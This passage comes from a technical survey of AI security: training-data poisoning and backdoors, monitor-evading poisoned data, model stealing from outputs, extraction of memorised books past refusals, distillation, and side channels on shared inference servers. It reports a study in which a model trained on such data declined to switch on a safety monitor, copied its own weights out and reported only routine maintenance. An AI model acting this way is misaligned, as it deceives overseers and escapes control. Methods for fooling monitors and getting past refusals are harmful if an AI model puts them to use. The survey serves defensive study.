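Many pairs of values satisfy this, but the pressure to keep weights small during training favours a large $a$ and a small $b$. With a small $b$, the model answers a question such as "Michael here, tell me a short story" in English, because the question contains the name but not the task. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the German trait, forces $a$ to 0. Then $b$ must be 1, so the name alone is enough to make the model answer in German.

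This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results. Their poisoned documents were always mixed with vast amounts of text without the trigger, so the contrast was present from the start. The clean text that weakened their backdoor came after the poisoned documents.

The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Developers sometimes add such prompts hoping that the model will cheat only when told to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the cheating prompt. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean ones with a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt was 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed near its level before training.

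A company could buy a data set, fine-tune a trial model on it and find nothing wrong, then mix the data with similar material of its own and end up with a backdoored model. The trial would have had to use the final mixture to reveal the problem. The attacker needs some luck or inside knowledge, because the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format.

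### Data that looks harmless

Developers also screen training examples for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

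According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each data set had up to 5,000 examples, and the screen rejected a set if the monitor flagged more than 10% of its examples or more than 100 in total. One set that passed had questions and answers about a beekeeping school that teaches students to interfere with the hive as little as possible. The model trained on it described a safety monitor as a thought-surveillance device and declined to switch it on. The highest-scoring set contained monologues by people in ordinary jobs who quietly control small details. In a test, the model trained on that set copied its own weights to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance.

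The test favoured the attacker. Claude had full access to the monitor and didn't have to make its data resemble real training data. A stranger trying to poison a commercial model would have neither advantage. Still, the result shows that every example in a dataset can pass screening even when the dataset as a whole is harmful, because the pattern emerges only across thousands of examples.

Screening fine-tuning data for its likely effect, as well as its content, may help. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), language models predict what misbehaviour a data set will cause, and software uses the predictions to remove examples. On a public set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, this method left three of four target models less misaligned than any other method compared, and it tied for the best result on the fourth. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo,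 Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each example contributes to emergent misalignment. Removing the most influential examples could weaken the effect substantially, but removing the least influential ones could strengthen it.

### Provenance, custody and access

When a developer can't reliably judge training data by its content, they can also check where it came from. Provenance records help with purchased data and with text that other models wrote. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that records of agents' actions can still carry the disposition of the model that generated them after the harmful actions are removed, so a developer should know which model wrote the data. Provenance is least useful for text from the public web, because anyone can publish 250 documents there.

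The weights need protection because a thief can remove the refusals from a stolen copy, and an intruder who replaces the file on the provider's server changes the model for every customer. Checking a digital signature would detect the replaced file but, as with chat templates, not a backdoor that was there before signing.

With closed weights, a provider can filter requests and answers, restrict fine-tuning and prefilling, suspend customers who misuse the model, and replace the model if it finds a flaw. A provider that publishes the weights gives up this control over every copy. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out that the developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Open weights also have security benefits. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, and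 most of the experiments on refusals described here depended on open weights.

A developer who publishes weights can still choose what the model learns, and erasing refusals can't unlock a dangerous skill the model never learned. Moonshot tried to limit hacking skill this way in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the text used in later stages of training and from the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

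The model's failure rate on the tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still did better than its predecessor. Removing the specialised material could have only a limited effect, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Refusals would have added little protection against this kind of request. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the predecessor helped to develop exploits without objecting when British and American government institutes tested it.

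To recover the missing 9.5 points, someone would have to find suitable training material and pay for the training, whereas Arditi and colleagues needed only 256 short prompts to locate a refusal direction. Leaving material out therefore hinders misuse more than refusals do, but the developer has to choose what to leave out before training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for postponing that choice by confining dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights during training, so that the developer can remove it afterwards.

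## What a model's outputs reveal about its weights and training data

Even when a provider keeps a model's weights private, customers receive the text it generates and sometimes token probabilities. Outsiders have used these outputs to work out part of the weights, identify the model, recover passages of its training text and train other models to copy its skills.

### The scores give away the last layer

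Let $h$ be the model's final internal vector for the last token (the hidden vector) and $W$ the matrix that turns it into the vocabulary scores $z$:

$$z = Wh$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 entries and the model's width, the number of entries in its hidden vector, is 4,096. The score vector $z$ has 100,000 numbers, but it is always a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of $W$. In a tiny model with three tokens and a width of one, $W$ might be the single column (2, 1, −1). If the first token's score is 6, the other two must be 3 and −3.

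An observer who sends $n$ different prompts can put the score vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$:

$$Q=[z_1\,\cdots\,z_n]=W\,[h_1\,\cdots\,h_n],\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q)\le 4096$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. If the prompts are varied enough, each of the first 4,096 responses adds a new direction and later ones add none, so the observer needs slightly more than 4,096 responses to find the width. In practice, rounding errors make the exact rank unreliable, so the observer might collect 5,000 responses and compute the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the responses extend in each independent direction. About 4,096 of the singular values will be large and the rest close to zero.

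Services usually return log-probabilities instead of scores. Within one response, each token's log-probability differs from its score by the same constant. Subtracting the response's average log-probability from each value removes that constant.

The calculation also gives the observer $W$ up to an unknown change of coordinates, that is, $WG$ for some 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $G$. A model with the matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ would produce exactly the same scores, so the observer can't determine $G$ from the scores alone.

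### What two teams recovered in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently applied this to commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. A customer could push four other tokens into the top five with each request and so recover the scores of all 100,000 tokens in 25,000 requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting 4,096 full sets of scores this way would cost $512, or $2,724 after allowing for random variation in OpenAI's answers.

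With OpenAI's permission, Carlini's team recovered the last layers of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. Ada's width was 1,024 and babbage's was 2,048. The team also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 widths and asked the team not to publish them.

Finlayson's team examined another version of GPT-3.5 and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted responses would make the estimate too high. The power-of-two pattern is weak evidence, since Carlini's team found a width of 1,536 in another OpenAI model, babbage-002.

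OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities is not enough if customers can still set a bias, because they can raise a token's bias until it becomes the top answer and infer its score from the bias required. The best such method needed 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 with log-probabilities visible. Removing the bias option stops every method that either team knew of.

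The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 0.3% of the weights in Solar Open 2. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that the attack doesn't extend to earlier layers because many different sets of weights there can produce identical outputs. In a toy model of width 64, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without affecting any output, so no number of queries could have recovered those weights. The proportion doesn't carry over to real models, because the toy model's inputs varied in only eight directions.

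### Recognising a model from its answers

The space that a model's scores occupy also identifies the model, because two models with separately trained last layers almost never share it. This can help customers check which model answered, which they otherwise have to take on trust. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Those providers may have compressed the model to save money or substituted a different one.

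A provider could learn a model's score space from queries and then fake it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and every score vector from that model lies on the ellipsoid's surface. At a width of 4,096, the ellipsoid has about 8.4 million free coefficients, so a forger would need millions of full responses to fit it. Doubling the width would multiply the fitting time by roughly 64. The researchers fitted the ellipsoid for a model with one million weights. Checking the signature requires log-probabilities and the secret ellipsoid, so an ordinary customer would need an auditor the provider trusts.

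Other tests need only the model's text output. *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect a provider that sends 10% of requests to a different model, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested. However, *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider can fine-tune a weak model to imitate the answers an auditor expects. These tests are therefore better at catching careless substitution than deliberate fraud.

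### Hidden states contain the prompt

Hidden vectors, also called hidden states, are as sensitive as the text that produced them, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost every possible setting of a transformer's weights, two different inputs never give the same hidden states. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models.

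The text is practical to recover because the attention mask makes the hidden state at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Someone who has the weights and the hidden states can try every vocabulary entry in the first position until one produces the matching hidden state, then repeat this for each later position. For a 200-token email and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 20 million trials, whereas there are $100{,}000^{200}$ possible emails of that length. The SipIt algorithm recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

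The proof covers only exact hidden states, so it doesn't guarantee that the text can be recovered after heavy rounding or added noise. An attacker also needs the model's weights, which are public for open models. A company that splits a model between a user's computer and a server, and sends hidden states between them, is in effect sending the user's text. It should encrypt the states as it would the text, and deleting the text from its records achieves little if it keeps the states. The embeddings that search systems store for whole documents raise a related problem, which belongs in the discussion of retrieval.

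Output probabilities carry much of the same information as the final hidden state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the full set of next-token probabilities gives that state, up to a linear transformation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that these probabilities almost always determine the whole input. A service that returned all of them could leak a confidential system prompt, though finding the prompt can be hard even when only one input fits.

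### Training text that comes back out

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual standard for extraction as a match of at least 50 tokens (about 37 words). Length matters because short matches can happen by chance. If a fluent writer had an even chance of choosing each next token correctly, they would match seven tokens once in 128 attempts and 50 tokens about once in $10^{15}$.

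Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book with an instruction to continue it exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the team varied the wording of the instruction at random until one version worked. Only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words counted. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

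| Model | Attempts to get past refusal | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety. They mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a control, they used a novel published after the models were trained, and none of the four models could continue it.

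GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a refusal doesn't remove the text from the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into prose, training on some books and testing on others. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by unrelated authors, with some passages more than 460 words long. Models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced almost no long passages, so learning the task alone doesn't explain the effect.

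Their headline result, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less well supported. It counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at every excerpt. Cooper, who co-led the earlier book study, objects that such short matches can be coincidences and that the detailed summaries may give away the wording. The team's breakdown supports part of this objection. When the training and test authors differed, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of a book, were in passages of more than 50 words. Some results were much higher. For example, GPT-4o produced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of that length.

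Models memorise text more readily when it is repeated in their training data, and famous books are an extreme case because many copies of them circulate. A private email that appears only once is probably safer. But a company that trains a mail assistant on its staff's emails should assume that an employee could extract passages that recur in them, such as a standard contract or a password pasted into many messages. Removing such text before training protects it better than teaching the model to withhold it.

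### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, training adjusts the student $\pi_S$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Distillation is ordinary next-token training on a teacher model's answers. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a security problem when an outsider uses it to copy skills the provider meant to keep to itself, perhaps without the refusals that came with them.

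The formula uses only the answer, which is what the customer pays for. Someone trying to copy the model can ask for the same proof as a mathematician, and leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to both. Providers therefore try to withhold information that accompanies the answer, especially the model's written reasoning, which they replace with a summary.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that showing only summaries of a model's reasoning offers little protection against distillation. They had a weak model expand the summaries into full reasoning and trained a student on the result. After further reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as one trained on the original reasoning. The method also worked with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

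A provider can also alter the answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes the teacher's choice of words so that its reasoning makes poor training material. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, students trained on altered reasoning did worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap unless the alteration was so strong that it ruined the teacher too. The students in the reinforcement learning tests had at most 3 billion weights, and the tasks were mathematical, so the results don't imply that anyone can copy a whole frontier model this way. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard, notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or replace advanced computing power.

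On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used proxy services to get around regional restrictions. They also allege Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

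China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. At talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly said they were open to action against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

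The ministry defended the technique but didn't address the alleged use of proxies, which would break the providers' terms even if distillation itself is legal. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists among the copied models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

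### What the restrictions cost honest users

Hiding token probabilities doesn't affect the mail assistant's owner, who never sees them. It does affect developers who use them to measure a model's uncertainty, and auditors who use them to check which model a provider is running. Removing the bias option gives developers one less way to control a model's wording. Carlini and colleagues suggest two milder changes. Providers could replace the bias option with a list of tokens the model must not produce, or they could forbid using bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Either change would be a small loss in exchange for protecting the last layer, but neither protects against distillation.

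Rate limits can slow any kind of extraction that needs many requests, but they also restrict large customers, and an attacker can get around them by spreading requests over many accounts. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could reach in a few months. A provider would have to link the accounts to notice the extraction, which requires keeping and comparing more records of honest customers' activity.

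An output check compares the model's answer with a collection of protected texts and blocks long matches. It interferes with few ordinary requests, but it can't easily distinguish memorised text from text the user supplied. If the owner asks the mail assistant to quote a clause from a publisher's contract, the check might block a legitimate answer. It can also miss a book that the model reproduces in small pieces or with slight changes. Ahmed and colleagues encountered such a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro and got around it by changing their settings and the wording of their requests. The check doesn't stop distillation, because the student model learns from new text.

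The American agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. How much harm this does depends on how often the suspicion is wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 90 copiers and 99 honest customers, who then get worse answers without knowing it. Asking flagged customers to verify their identity would be less harmful, because honest customers would at least notice and could object.

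## Shared servers: caches, batches and expert routing

A provider's server processes requests from many customers at once, and the methods it uses to save computation can leak information from one customer to another. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel, because the observer learns something from the timing, size or load of a computation, not from its content.

A server handles each request in two stages. In the prefill stage, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Every decode step must read the model's weights from memory, however few tokens it handles, so the server runs several customers' requests through the model together as a batch. It also stores intermediate results in case a later request can use them.

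### Why a repeated opening returns faster

Attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. The server keeps them in memory in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Because the attention mask hides later text from each token, two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens. The server can therefore reuse them for the second prompt. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, this reuse cuts the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%. Agents benefit especially, because the harness resends the whole growing context each time it calls the model.

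The shorter wait also reveals that someone has sent the same opening before. In an example with invented timings, prefill takes 0.2 milliseconds per token, and the network and queue add 100 milliseconds on average, give or take 50. A bidder for a company wants to know whether anyone has recently asked the model about a certain 4,000-token contract, so the bidder sends the contract followed by a 50-token question. If the contract is not in the cache, the server processes all 4,050 tokens, and the first token arrives after about 910 milliseconds. If another customer's request left the contract in a shared cache, the server processes only the question, and the wait is about 110 milliseconds. The difference is large enough for the bidder to tell the two cases apart with one request.

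Reading a text that the bidder doesn't already have is much harder. Suppose only the price in the contract is unknown. A correct guess of the next token shortens the wait by 0.2 milliseconds, far less than the random variation. The bidder would need about 250,000 measurements to reduce the uncertainty of the average to half that difference, and can't simply repeat the measurement, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and every later attempt hits it.

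A cache hit also requires the prompts to match from the first token. In the mail assistant, the plumber's email comes after the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the owner's notes, so an outsider who doesn't know those notes word for word can't test whether the email is cached. Prompts that begin with a public document or a standard form are much more exposed.

### What audits of commercial services found

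*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared response times for 250 of these matching prompts with those for 250 entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

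Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. One of the seven was OpenAI, for a model that turns text into embeddings. Prompts that began the same but ended differently could reuse that model's cache, which is only possible if the computation for each token doesn't depend on the text after it. The model therefore had to be of the same masked type as a chatbot, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

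Gu and colleagues could not extract other people's prompts token by token, because they could not reliably detect when one more token was cached. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three published attacks reconstructed prompts every time, but laboratory conditions can make this far easier. Gu and colleagues describe a simulated attack with no network delay, in which the attacker cleared the cache between measurements. Even then, each token took over 200 measurements on average. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the public record of this leak in the popular serving program vLLM, rates its severity at 2.6 out of 10.

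At least five providers changed their systems after Gu and colleagues told them. The underlying fault was that servers looked up stored results by the tokens alone, without regard to who had sent them. vLLM now lets each request include a secret value, called a salt, in the lookup. The server divides a prompt into blocks of tokens $b_1, b_2,\dots$ and gives each block an identifier computed by a hash function $H$:

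$$h_1=H(\text{salt},\,b_1),\qquad h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,b_i)$$

A different salt changes the first identifier and therefore all the later ones, so two customers with different salts never reuse each other's cached blocks. OpenAI states that organisations never share a cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states the same rule and adds that, on some platforms, even workspaces within one organisation have separate caches.

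### Many people behind one account

These rules treat everyone who uses an account as a single party, which is wrong for companies that resell access. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, examined OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its users' requests to model providers under its own credentials. Customers who went directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks did not share a cache. When two users went through OpenRouter, the cache served the second user's matching prompt in every case at Groq and in 4.8% of cases at OpenAI. An attacker could detect these cache hits without measuring response times, because both providers include the number of cached tokens in their responses. At Fireworks, response times revealed the sharing. Users who supplied their own provider credentials no longer shared a cache. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey had received no further response after giving its team access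 to the code.

The maker of a mail assistant can create the same problem by serving all owners through one account. OpenAI's documentation recommends a separate cache key for each customer, partly to prevent "cache-hit probing".

Even an account with a single owner may need finer separation. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, point out that an agent sends requests nobody reviews, so a hostile email could make it test whether another of the owner's agents has processed a particular document. In their experiment on a cluster with separate caches per account, an attacker inside the victim's account identified the victim's prompt among eight candidates 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the leak is real but noisy.

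Separate caches make the server repeat work. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that isolation raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion weights at moderate load. In Sun and Xiao's tests, separating accounts kept throughput at 94.5% of the full-sharing level when customers mostly repeated their own text, and at 80% when they repeated more of each other's.

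Both teams propose to keep sharing the cache but hide the hits. The server uses the stored results but delays the first token until it would have arrived without them. The graphics processor (GPU) is free for other work in the meantime, so throughput barely falls. Sun and Xiao kept about 98% of it with every request isolated, and their classifier could no longer detect hits beyond measurement noise. Customers lose most of the speed advantage on hidden hits, which Sun and Xiao's system delayed by 0.34 seconds on average.

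This is harder on a cluster than on one machine. A gateway tends to send a request to the machine that has already cached its opening, so a hit can put the request in a different queue. Sun and Xiao's gateway determines where the request would have gone without the hit it is hiding, and imitates the wait on that machine.

### The rhythm of an encrypted answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length, because it adds a constant amount to that length. Someone watching the traffic on a café's Wi-Fi can therefore see the size and arrival time of each message, without needing an account with the provider. If every message carries one token, the observer can work out that "Forward", "the" and "invoice" are 7, 3 and 7 characters long.

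Speculative decoding makes the arrival times more informative. A small draft model guesses the next $k$ tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability $a$, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^k=\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

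With four guesses per pass, this gives 4.1 tokens for predictable text ($a=0.9$) but only 1.9 for unusual text ($a=0.5$), so a standard clause arrives about twice as fast as an original sentence. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) cites 2024 work in which Carlini and Nasr used such timing differences to tell prompts apart by observing network traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether ordinary streaming reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then tested whether classifiers trained on packet sizes and timings could recognise the topic in 20 versions the classifiers had not seen.

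The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100% and a random one about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, mostly from sizes alone. The score was still 83.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens per message.

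McDonald and Bar Or also project that, if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, an observer could catch a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. Their test was too small to support this much confidence. The published percentages imply that it contained about 2,340 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100% to below 5% at that recall. Zero false alarms in 2,340 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.13%, which would mean 13 false alarms for every conversation on the topic. The classifier clearly recognises the topic, but the results don't establish that a government could pick out single conversations from a whole country's traffic. An observer who watched the same person repeatedly could be more certain.

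They tested three defences, and each removed only part of the signal:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which the defences protected unusually poorly. Microsoft hosted the model in the first test and OpenAI in the other two. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models. Fake messages double or triple the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, while other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, though their classifiers improved with more data.

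### Neighbours in a batch

Customers whose requests share a batch normally don't affect each other's answers, because attention runs separately for each request. But some shortcuts calculate one quantity from the whole batch.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, studied one such shortcut in quantization, which rounds a model's internal numbers to save memory and time. A common method maps them to 256 levels, separated by

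$$\alpha=\frac{\max(X)-\min(X)}{255}.$$

If $X$ contains the whole batch, a neighbour's values affect how the attacker's values are rounded. Suppose the attacker's values lie between −1 and 1. If the attacker's request is alone in the batch, 0.5 is rounded to 0.502. If a neighbour's request contains the value 10, the rounding levels are farther apart and 0.5 is rounded to 0.518. This slightly changes the probabilities in the attacker's own answer, and the attacker can compare them with the probabilities that each possible token in the neighbour's request would have produced.

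With only two requests in the batch, Foerster and colleagues recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the victim's tokens. A real attacker would have to get into the victim's batch, see log-probabilities and cope with small random differences between machines. Calculating a separate $\alpha$ for each token removes the leak completely, preserves accuracy better and can be faster on current GPUs. Many serving programs already do this, but vLLM used a shared $\alpha$ by default in one of its 8-bit modes.

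A mixture of experts can connect neighbours in another way. For a token with internal vector $x$, the router calculates a weight for every expert and uses only the $k$ experts with the largest weights:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_r x),\qquad y=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Top}_k(p)} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

$W_r$ is the router's learned matrix, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. If four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k=2$, the result is $0.5E_1(x)+0.3E_2(x)$. Many models rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to one.

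In the routing described so far, each token's result depends only on its own vector. If each expert has a limited number of places per batch, the result can also depend on the other tokens in the batch. Solar Open 2 has 320 experts and uses 8 for each token, so each expert would receive 25 tokens on average from a batch of 1,000. Suppose a server reserved 30 places per expert. An attacker who filled the batch with tokens that all prefer the same expert could take all 30 of its places, and a victim's token would then be processed without that expert. Foerster and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hayes and colleagues that degraded and even steered other users' answers in this way.

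This competition can also reveal a prompt. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a design in which each expert chooses the tokens it scores highest in the batch. If the attacker's guess matches the victim's text so far, both tokens have the same vector and tie for a place. The way the software breaks ties then affects the attacker's output. The attack recovered whole prompts from a two-layer model with about 100 queries per token.

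That result applies to one design, not to every mixture of experts. If the router picks experts for each token separately and the server always has room for the token, tokens don't compete for places. Timing is still a problem, because how long a step takes depends on which experts its tokens use. For this reason, one version of Sun and Xiao's defence failed to hide cache hits when they first applied it to the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had to imitate the content of the work that a cache hit skips, as well as its length.

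Anyone who holds a model's weights can also switch off any expert by changing its router score, without retraining. If the model's refusals depended on a few experts, switching those off would be another way to remove the refusals.

### Faults in memory and in ordinary software

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips. A program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. One flipped bit in a model's weights can matter a great deal. In the usual 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes 0.5 into 32,768.

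*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to cause such flips on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000, and used them to reduce a model's accuracy. Later attacks gained control of the whole system. NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence. The attacker has to control memory accesses very precisely. Someone who only sends prompts has much less of this control, so the danger is greatest where customers run their own programs on a shared GPU.

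Serving software also has ordinary bugs, which can do more damage than any of the timing leaks. In vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, an invalid image produced an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where code is in memory. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the leaked address reduced the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could then use a second bug, in a decoder for JPEG2000 images, to run commands on the server.

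GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a link to a malicious video was enough to exploit the flaw and that a default installation didn't ask for a password. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because it leads to full compromise of the server. An intruder could then read prompts directly instead of inferring them from delays. But the faulty image decoder isn't inherent to language models, and upgrading to version 0.14.1 removes the flaw without making the service slower or less useful.

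### Which leaks isolation can remove

Providers can isolate customers from each other to keep one customer's data out of another's computation. If an observer sees only the outward signs of a computation, the provider has to hide those signs instead, usually by making the service slower.

| Leak | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hits between customers | Separate caches | Repeated work, 5% to 20% of throughput in Sun and Xiao's tests |
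| Shared rounding in a batch | A separate scale for each token | Little or none |
| Competition for experts | Room for every token's chosen experts | Spare capacity |
| Cache hits in a cache that stays shared | Delaying the fast answers | Most of the customer's time saving |
| Sizes and rhythm of a stream | Equal messages at fixed intervals | Delay and extra traffic |

Load is harder to attribute to a particular design, since any shared machine may slow down when another user gives it work. Only a separate machine would certainly prevent this, but it would lose the savings of sharing. Sun and Xiao tested whether the slowdown is detectable on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services. They sent one prompt of about 100,000 tokens or more alongside many short requests, and looked for its effect on the short requests' waiting times. An observer timing a single short request would have been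 right at most 52% of the time about whether the long prompt was present, compared with 50% by guessing. The test covered one small model per company, so it doesn't exclude larger effects elsewhere.

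## Images, sound and video as inputs

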